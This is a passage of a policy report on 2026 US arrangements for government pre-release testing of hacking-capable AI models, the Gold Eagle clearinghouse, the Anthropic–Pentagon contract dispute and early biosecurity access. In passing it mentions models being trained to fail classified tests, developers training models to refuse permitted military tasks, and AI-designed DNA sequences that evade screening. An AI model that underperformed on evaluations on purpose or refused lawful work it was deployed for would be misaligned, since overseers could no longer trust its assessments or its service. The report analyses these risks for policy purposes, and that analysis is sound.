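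Agencies' access to the model for their own use followed no plan. The NSA was using Mythos Preview by mid-April, even though the Defense Department, which oversees it, was trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk", according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had been briefed on the model but could not use it. The NSA, which both attacks and defends, had the model about two months before CISA, the main civilian agency for defence.

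### What the order provides

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to choose a threshold. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials. Four weeks before the order, the Commerce Department's testing centre was presenting itself as the industry's first point of contact. The order gives the department a consulting role in designing the tests but does not list it among those the NSA's director must consult about a designation.

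Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and use.
3. Work with the government to select "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

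The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence or require approval before release. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with volunteer AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would keep several organizations from searching the same software for the same flaws, check the flaws they reported, and help decide which patches should come first. This would help with the overload of reports that open-source maintainers faced in 2026.

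CISA also had 30 days to help agencies, state and local governments, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Project Glasswing mostly left these defenders out. But the order provides no new money for them. It asks officials to look for existing grants, which would go to people developing AI tools for finding flaws, while a rural hospital is more likely to need someone to install patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves funding for this help unclear, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse money in its 2027 budget.

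### What the 30 days come before

Summaries of the order differ on what the 30 days cover. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* describes a period when both government agencies and selected companies have the model before publication. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes government access up to 30 days before release, which most readers would take to mean public release.

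The order provides for developers to give the government access up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government counts as a trusted partner. Because "up to" makes 30 days a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's.

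The order offers the government early access to a model, but it leaves developers to decide whether defenders outside government, such as companies that make hospital software, get a head start over attackers. A developer could give the model to the government for 30 days, then release it to trusted partners in the morning and to everyone else that afternoon, and still comply fully with the order.

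It also means that a longer government review would delay other defenders. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, but Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it. If it also gave partners access only after the government, software makers could have waited three months while agencies had the model to themselves.

### One model through the process

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find security flaws in the login page of a hospital-records program and write exploits for them. The developer plans to give the model to partners on 9 April and, with safeguards, to the public two weeks later.

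| Date | Step | Who decides | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Ask whether the model is covered | Developer | Yes |
| 8 March | Designate it a covered frontier model | NSA director | No |
| 10 March | Give the government access for up to 30 days | Developer | Yes |
| By 9 April | Select trusted partners | Developer and government | Yes |
| 9 April | Give the partners access | Developer | Yes |
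| 23 April | Release the model to the public | Developer | Yes, and it needs no licence |

The developer can refuse every step except the designation. It may not learn how the model scored, because the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". In practice, though, the NSA can't test an unreleased model without access to it. If the developer had said nothing on 1 March, the NSA might have had to wait until 23 April to test the public version.

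The order doesn't cover disagreements between the developer and the government about a partner. The government might object to a foreign supplier of hospital software, or the developer might not want to help a competitor. The developer formally keeps the final say because it can leave the process and choose partners alone, as Anthropic did in April.

Suppose the company behind the records program is a partner and finds a flaw on its first day of access, 9 April. If checking the flaw takes a week, writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 40 days, the hospitals are protected from it on 9 June. If a government tester had found the same flaw on 10 March and reported it the day after checking it, the hospitals would have been protected on 11 May, about four weeks sooner. The government's 30 days can therefore help hospitals, but only if agencies search for flaws in that time and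 report them. The order doesn't require either. It leaves each developer to negotiate how agencies may use the model.

How voluntary the process is also depends on what else the government can do to a developer that refuses. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of its kind. The department didn't need the new order to do it. A developer thinking of declining a review would surely remember that letter. TechTarget (2026) also doubts that review will be voluntary in practice for companies seeking federal contracts.

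### CISA gets Mythos

CISA was poorly equipped to use early access. It had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The agency's acting director had recently told employees that it planned to hire again.

In June, officials discussed having CISA coordinate scans of federal networks with Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June but still had no clear White House guidance on how to use it, DiMolfetta reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By then, about two months had passed since the launch, which is roughly a third to a half of the head start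 implied by AISI's estimate for open-weight models.

The access seems to have produced results fairly quickly. According to CPO Magazine, unnamed sources told reporters in July that a CISA team that tests other agencies' security had used Mythos to find a "large number" of flaws in government software. The sources gave no exact number, nobody confirmed the story publicly, and it covers flaws found rather than fixed.

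### An unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished and that companies would meet to discuss it the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and the threshold are classified. The White House also declined to publish the framework, which is unclassified.

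A few days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed what outsiders still didn't know: how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether taking part was really voluntary. Once the framework was finished, only people who could read it had the answers.

Open-weight models are one publicly known exclusion. In August the White House told developers that the testing programme would not include them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). On the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open models. The exclusion makes some sense, since nobody can reserve a model for trusted partners once anyone can download it. But the government could still test such a model before its developer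 publishes the weights, which is the last chance to stop or delay the release. Defenders also have a particular reason to learn what the next open-weight model can do, since it may end their head start.

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review before its September release. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the process "productive", CBS News reported on 10 September. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or reveal that one took place. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long agencies had it, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. OpenAI had already limited access to the model's attack capabilities under its own policy, so the review may have changed very little.

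The NSA wanted more access than the order offered. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He did not say which companies were taking part in the programme. Defense One (2026) reported in September that the agency was dealing heavily with frontier AI companies. The order's framework concerns only covered models, but the NSA can also seek access under a security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June. It tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" for their staff to use, and that use isn't limited to defence.

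### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days after its deadline, under the name Gold Eagle. In its announcement, the White House (2026) claimed that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws, ranking them and coordinating checks, but it gave no numbers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials had not said which agency would run it from day to day or how they would protect the data. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but can't order a company to make them.

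In August, CISA and the Treasury introduced Gold Eagle, software that helps sort the reports (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September note from the law firm Wiley, Gold Eagle takes in flaws that AI models have found, checks them and removes duplicates. It then reports them to the makers of the affected software through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. People who find flaws by older methods still use VINCE directly.

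Gold Eagle could shorten the queue of unchecked findings from Anthropic's open-source work if it can check them quickly. Its capacity depends on its staff and tools, and the government has released no figures on either. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the promises at the launch were overblown but expected some help deciding what to patch first. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, wanted "ruthless prioritization", and the agency issued a directive encouraging civilian agencies to first fix the flaws most likely to cause harm. Such directives generally don't bind private companies, including private hospitals.

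Companies have reasons to hesitate before sharing. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems could become a target if they held so much sensitive data about cyber threats. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reported in December that an intruder had got into systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and that the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches. The article doesn't connect these breaches with Gold Eagle, but the Treasury is one of the agencies running it.

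Banks also wanted to know who would see their data and what those people could do with it, according to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*. The NSA helped form the clearinghouse, so a supplier might fear that a flaw it reported would reach people who break into foreign networks. A published rule that agencies may use Gold Eagle's reports only for repairs would reduce that fear. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* concluded that the project's success depends on whether industry trusts it.

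Uncertain legal protection was also an obstacle to sharing information. A 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. In September it was due to expire at the end of the month, and by mid-November it had been extended only to December. On 12 November the president's AI task force was still discussing how to get infrastructure operators to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. This suggests that, four months after the launch, officials thought too many operators were keeping such information to themselves.

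By early December, the government had apparently not published a count of the repairs Gold Eagle had led to or a list of trusted partners. The order didn't set a deadline for choosing partners or require anyone to name them, so the government may have chosen some in secret.

The administration's attention had partly shifted away from early access. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a turn towards a lighter approach than the June order. The task force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates for these controls, the first at the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls may make the models safer to use,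 but they don't determine which defenders get a model early.

### The dispute over secrecy

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected on the day of the order that the NSA decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". He wrote that a developer can decline the programme but not the label. The order's terms support this, and under them the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

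The label does little harm by itself, however. Under the order, it leads only to a voluntary request for access and perhaps to help for hospitals. It would matter more if other officials used it, for instance to decide which models to put under export controls. Koopman worries about a developer whose model is wrongly labeled, but for defenders it would be worse if the NSA's tests missed a dangerous skill. The developer might then release the model normally, hospital suppliers would get no early access, and nobody outside the government could examine the tests to find out why they missed it.

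The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to fail them, and a hostile state could learn which attacks the NSA considers hard. But AISI publishes its results without giving away the solutions to its exercises, and the government could do the same with its designations. The risk of helping attackers can't explain why the framework is unpublished, since the government didn't consider it sensitive enough to classify. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

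Giving the decision to the NSA has a clear advantage because few organisations know as much about sophisticated attacks. But the NSA can also gain from a flaw that stays unfixed. It has kept a flaw secret for its own use before, and the order contains no rule about flaws that its staff find during the 30 days. CSIS supported a government review on the condition that agencies not keep such flaws for spying. Adding that condition would fix the problem while leaving the decision with the NSA.

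Supporters of the order mainly argue that it allows speed. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called shortening the review from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. His concern was competition with China, but a shorter review also gets the model to other defenders sooner. The order also doesn't require licensing, so a software maker that urgently needs a model doesn't have to wait for an official to approve it.

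A voluntary system covers only the developers who join. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways it could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might refuse to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. It also notes bills in Congress that would make testing mandatory for some models. A law could close the first of these gaps without creating a licensing requirement by obliging every developer to submit to tests but leaving it free to release the model afterwards.

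### Proposed repairs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) proposes two changes that would keep the order's structure. It first objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres to assess models. These are non-profit laboratories that work mostly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federation argues that the centres can be impartial because they take no money from the developers whose models they would test. They already have secure buildings and staff with experience of AI and cybersecurity, which would limit the extra time and cost.

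These centres would be a useful check on technical errors, but they are less independent of the government than of the developers. Several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, for much of their work. A centre that said the NSA had set the threshold in the wrong place would be criticising an important customer, and if its report were classified, the public would not see it. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of the proposed assessors, also provides the platform that Gold Eagle depends on.

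The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe what an organisation does, so a company could see whether it qualified and object if officials passed over it for a less suitable competitor. This would also restore some of the influence that the Commerce Department's standards experts lost in June.

Publishing the criteria seems more valuable and would be easier. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that admits, for example, companies whose software runs in more than a hundred hospitals, because anyone can already find out which companies those are. With the rule published, a company that makes records software would know whether to prepare its staff and systems before the next model arrives. The rule would still need a date by which partners receive the model and a minimum period of early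 access before public release, since the order provides neither.

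## Government editions of commercial models and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Executive Order 14409 concerns models with advanced hacking skills. For everyday work, an agency can use a government edition, a version of a commercial model that its developer offers to public bodies on special terms. It runs on systems that meet government security rules and may refuse fewer requests than the public version. Government editions can make agencies dependent on a few companies. In 2026, the Defense Department and Anthropic fought publicly over who sets the limits on such a model.

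### How a government edition differs

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025. Agencies ran it in their own Microsoft cloud accounts, so prompts and documents stayed on systems they already controlled. By August 2026, OpenAI was also serving agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, its ordinary business product. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that GPT-5.6 was available there for government work and that the product had approval under FedRAMP, a federal programme that reviews cloud services' security so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch.

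Anthropic's Claude Gov is a separate set of models for national security work, which the Defense Department began using in March 2025. The fullest public description is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department. Anthropic trains the commercial Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

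Claude Gov's usage policy for the department was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection, and offensive as well as defensive cyber operations.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A disease agency presumably has to ask about things that would look suspicious coming from an anonymous customer.

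Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Department gave it the Top Secret clearance it needed to support classified projects. Claude received the highest cloud approvals for unclassified information in June 2025. The department and its cloud suppliers also test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations.

Because of these steps, ordinary agencies tend to get models later than companies do. Federal office staff got GPT-5.6 in early August, probably a month or so after its first outside users. But the NSA had Mythos Preview before most companies did. How early an agency gets access seems to depend more on its mission and its own dealings with the developer than on its being a public body.

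### One-dollar offers and the cost of leaving

In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1, under an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies. Google followed at 47 cents an agency through 2026, and xAI at 42 cents for 18 months.

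There is little to learn from renewals yet. GSA suspended Anthropic's models in February 2026, before the first year was over. OpenAI's year ended in August, and the price agencies have paid since is apparently not public. Google's and xAI's offers had not yet expired in early December.

A one-dollar price is good value if the agency can leave cheaply afterwards. Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees has used one company's model for a year, and a rival offers an equally good one for $2.4 million a year. Each employee would need five hours to learn the new tool and rewrite saved prompts, which at $50 an hour comes to $2.5 million across the agency. Adapting the agency's own software to the new model and getting the result approved would bring the cost of switching to $3 million. Over a three-year contract, that is $1 million a year, so the first company can charge almost $3.4 million a year,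 about 42 per cent more than the rival, and still keep the customer.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. GSA suspended it on USAi, a shared platform for agencies, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department was still asking its staff what depended on Claude and what could replace it.

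The Defense Department, by contrast, gave itself about six months. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report from late March that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. Switching is evidently much easier for an office that uses a model as a chatbot than for a military that has built it into other systems. But nobody seems to have measured what work the civilian agencies lost, so their quick removals don't show that leaving did no harm.

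### Whether the work improved

There is little evidence that government editions have improved agencies' work. Anthropic testified in the lawsuit that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". Neither statement measures Claude's effect on agencies' work. The military's continued use of Claude during a war suggests that officers found it useful, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

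Trials of ordinary office tools offer a little more evidence. State employees in a Pennsylvania pilot estimated that ChatGPT saved them 95 minutes on each day they used it, but people are poor judges of their own time savings. Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a stricter test of Microsoft's Copilot in late 2024, comparing some tasks done with and without the tool. Users summarised documents faster and better but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that its overall productivity had risen.

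Counts of users or prompts are weaker evidence than either trial, because staff will readily try a tool that costs their agency a dollar, whether or not it is useful. A benefits office could learn more by giving a government edition to half its teams, then comparing the two groups on how long claims take and how many decisions are later overturned.

### The two uses Anthropic excluded

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's shared AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.

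Anthropic gave a different reason for each. It thought AI enabled kinds of domestic surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough when a mistake could kill somebody. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, offered several times to help the department switch suppliers if it found these terms unacceptable.

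Both limits were contractual, and Anthropic could not see or stop what the department did with Claude. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, nevertheless wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that he meant Anthropic's December 2025 offer to let the department call the company to request an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably object to making that call during an operation, but the offer would have loosened the restriction.

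On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept it. If the company refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential.

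Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump issued his order to all federal agencies, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude in its payroll office. The department followed in early March with formal notices under two laws.

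Michael laid out the stated reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged the notices in separate courts on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results.

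| | Notice under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Notice under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism and had no basis to fear sabotage | The law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motive |
| Status in early December | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

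In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The first law concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the department had installed it. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and the department can test any replacement before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic.

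Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She did not order the department to buy Claude. Popular AI (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that a customer can reject a supplier's terms, but the government had also punished the company outside that transaction.

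The Washington court looked at a different risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to do things the department considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains restrictions into its models. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them legally irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

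The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than the results. As Lin found, Anthropic can't tamper with an installed model. But it could train the next one to refuse a military task, and the department's tests might not catch this. Every developer could do the same. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "otherwise manipulate" in the second law to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, the department could probably label any AI company whose models refuse some requests, including all the leading ones. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argues that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now presumptively covers every government contractor.

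Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December.

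Until it does, the Defense Department may keep removing Claude from its systems and may forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't stop civilian agencies from using Claude. It also doesn't restore Hegseth's wider ban, so the boot company can use Claude to run its payroll.

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the things Anthropic refused to do. His statement does not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. The court record, which is better evidence than a television interview, describes only two remaining exclusions, both narrower than the ones he described.

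### Working with a supposed saboteur

The government kept working with Anthropic while calling it a threat. Besides the NSA, NASA reportedly began using Mythos Preview in April, weeks after cutting off at least some access to Claude. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use Mythos Preview. Anthropic briefed senior officials before the model's release and met White House staff on 17 April to discuss working together. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch vulnerabilities.

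This distinction has some merit, since an analyst who uses Mythos to search code can check each flaw it reports, whereas a commander may have no time to check a model's advice during a battle. But if officials had believed that Anthropic would sabotage its models, they would hardly have wanted the NSA to rely on one. Lin treated the collaboration as evidence that the stated fear was not genuine, and noted that the government had not explained it.

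It does fit the simpler explanation that officials wanted the capability but objected to the terms. Anthropic therefore had the most bargaining power where its model was hardest to replace.

### The suppliers that took Anthropic's place

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. It said the department could use its models for all lawful purposes on classified networks, but not for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and some of its staff would have security clearances. Amodei reportedly called these protections "safety theater" in a message to employees.

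The two companies' limits sound almost the same but differ mainly in how they treat uses that are legal but alarming. Anthropic wanted to exclude the two uses whatever the law allowed, while OpenAI tied its limits much more closely to existing law and policy, which the government can change. However, OpenAI kept more technical control because it hosts its model and can apply filters that Anthropic could not apply to an installed copy of Claude. That could make OpenAI's limits easier to enforce, if it is willing to enforce them against a large customer.

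In May the department announced agreements with a wider group of companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to provide AI on its classified networks. The agreements make the department less dependent on any single developer. They also weaken each developer's ability to refuse a use, since the department can turn to another that has already passed the security checks.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

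Hegseth's case rests on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws and courts enforce them, but nobody elected Anthropic's board. If suppliers could each prohibit lawful uses they disliked, the military would have to plan around several companies' restrictions, and an officer might learn of one only when a model refused a request. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

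Anthropic's case starts from a company's ordinary freedom to decide what to sell. A developer also knows its model's failures better than a customer does, so Anthropic's warning that Claude is too unreliable to choose whom to kill deserves some weight. The argument about surveillance is more political. It assumes that legislators are too slow and that a company should refuse such uses until they catch up. Many people would welcome a company's refusal to assist mass surveillance, but they might feel differently if a company with other values refused to let a health agency use its model for vaccination campaigns.

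The two positions conflict less than the rhetoric makes it seem. The government can decide what is lawful, a company can decide what to provide, and if they disagree, the government can buy from another company. Amodei offered that outcome, Lin said the department was free to choose it, and it is consistent with Thayer's argument.

It works only if both sides are able to end the relationship. A military that has built its systems around one model can't replace it in a week, so the supplier's refusal works somewhat like a veto. A company that depends on federal contractors can't easily refuse a government that threatens to cut it off from all of them. Lawfare took a similar view soon after the ban, accepting that Claude raised real concerns about a supplier's reliability but arguing that the measures went beyond what the law allowed.

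### Contract terms that would limit the pressure

Companies can influence an agency without restricting how it uses their products. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, co-leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology that Hegseth set up in September. It works under Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups have sued over the panel's closed meetings and possible conflicts of interest. MITRE, which runs the project, says participants gain no advantage in winning contracts. The lawsuit is unresolved, but a supplier that helps the department decide what it will need has an opportunity to recommend its own products.

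The government put pressure on Anthropic through its other customers. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Nobody has independently confirmed that figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller developer might not have survived long enough to win in court, and one that watched the dispute may accept the government's next demand without contesting it.

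Some contract terms would protect an agency from its supplier:

- a cap on the renewal price, agreed before the one-dollar year begins;
- the right to take its prompts, records and custom tools to another supplier in a usable form;
- a complete list of excluded uses, including any refusals trained into the model, which the supplier can't extend during the contract;
- a guarantee that the current model will keep running for long enough to replace it, even if the two sides fall out.

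Others would protect a supplier from the state:

- an agreed right to exclude named uses, with termination of the contract as the government's only remedy if it later objects;
- written notice and time to answer before the agency labels the supplier a security risk, except in a real emergency;
- checks by an inspector general on whether the agency respects the excluded uses, since the supplier may be unable to see them.

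The inspector general's checks would fill the largest gap in the department's arrangement with Anthropic. The two sides argued for months over limits on the department's use of the model, but nobody outside the department could have verified that it was following them.

The protections for agencies are ordinary commercial terms, and a buyer as large as the federal government should be able to get most of them. The terms on termination and notice are harder to get, because a contract can't easily take away powers that Congress has given the defense secretary. The Washington court treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, reasoning that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If that part of the ruling stands, suppliers would need Congress to narrow the second law, for instance by limiting it to companies that are controlled by a hostile power or have concealed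 what their product does.

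## Early access for biosecurity

Safeguards can get in the way of public health work, as staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found when Claude refused some of their prompts in 2025. Public health bodies may therefore need special terms, and some people argue that they should also get new models early. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) applies the argument for a head start to biosecurity, or protection against natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. It proposes building defences with trusted partners before "less responsible actors" can use similar capabilities for harm.

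### What defenders could do with a few extra months

A public health agency could use a model to look for the first signs of an outbreak. These may be scattered across clinic records, genetic sequences from samples, farm reports and environmental tests, and a model could read all of these sources and flag anything unusual for a specialist to check. The agency could also use the model to rehearse its response, for example by exploring how an outbreak would spread if schools closed a week earlier, or which hospitals would run out of masks first.

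A vaccine developer could use a model to decide which of many possible designs to test in the laboratory. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an American research centre, plans to do something similar with altered enzymes that might be useful in treatments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

Companies that make DNA to order for laboratories use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. But AI tools can now design new sequences, which might do the same harm as known ones without resembling them. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that OpenAI supports, is building software that assesses what a sequence would do. A screener with early access to a new model could test whether the model's designs get past its checks, and then improve the checks.

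*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that tested whether biological AI tools could disguise sequences from screening. Some of the study's data and tools could have helped people evade screening, so Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS set up tiered access to them.

### Bodies cannot be patched

Screening is the part of biosecurity most like software security, because a company can update its checks quickly and every later order goes through the new version. Protecting people directly is much slower. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to millions of machines at once, but a vaccine must be tested in trials and manufactured before the public can get it. OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials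 and manufacturing. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reported that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, expects real laboratory work to remain the final test for a while.

Defenders in biology also have to choose what to prepare for. A company can search its own software for flaws and fix them. But a vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, so its developer must guess which threat will appear or wait until it does.

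The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready for its first authorisation within 100 days of a new threat being recognised. It calls this goal the 100 Days Mission. Suppose a vaccine developer gets a new model 180 days before attackers have a comparable one. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so 180 days is a plausible lead, although the gap in biology may be different. Suppose also that the developer meets the 100-day goal, that each person in a country of 60 million then needs two doses, and that factories supply a million doses a day.

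| Event | Developer prepares for the right disease at once | Unexpected disease recognised on day 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer gets the model | Day 0 | Day 0 |
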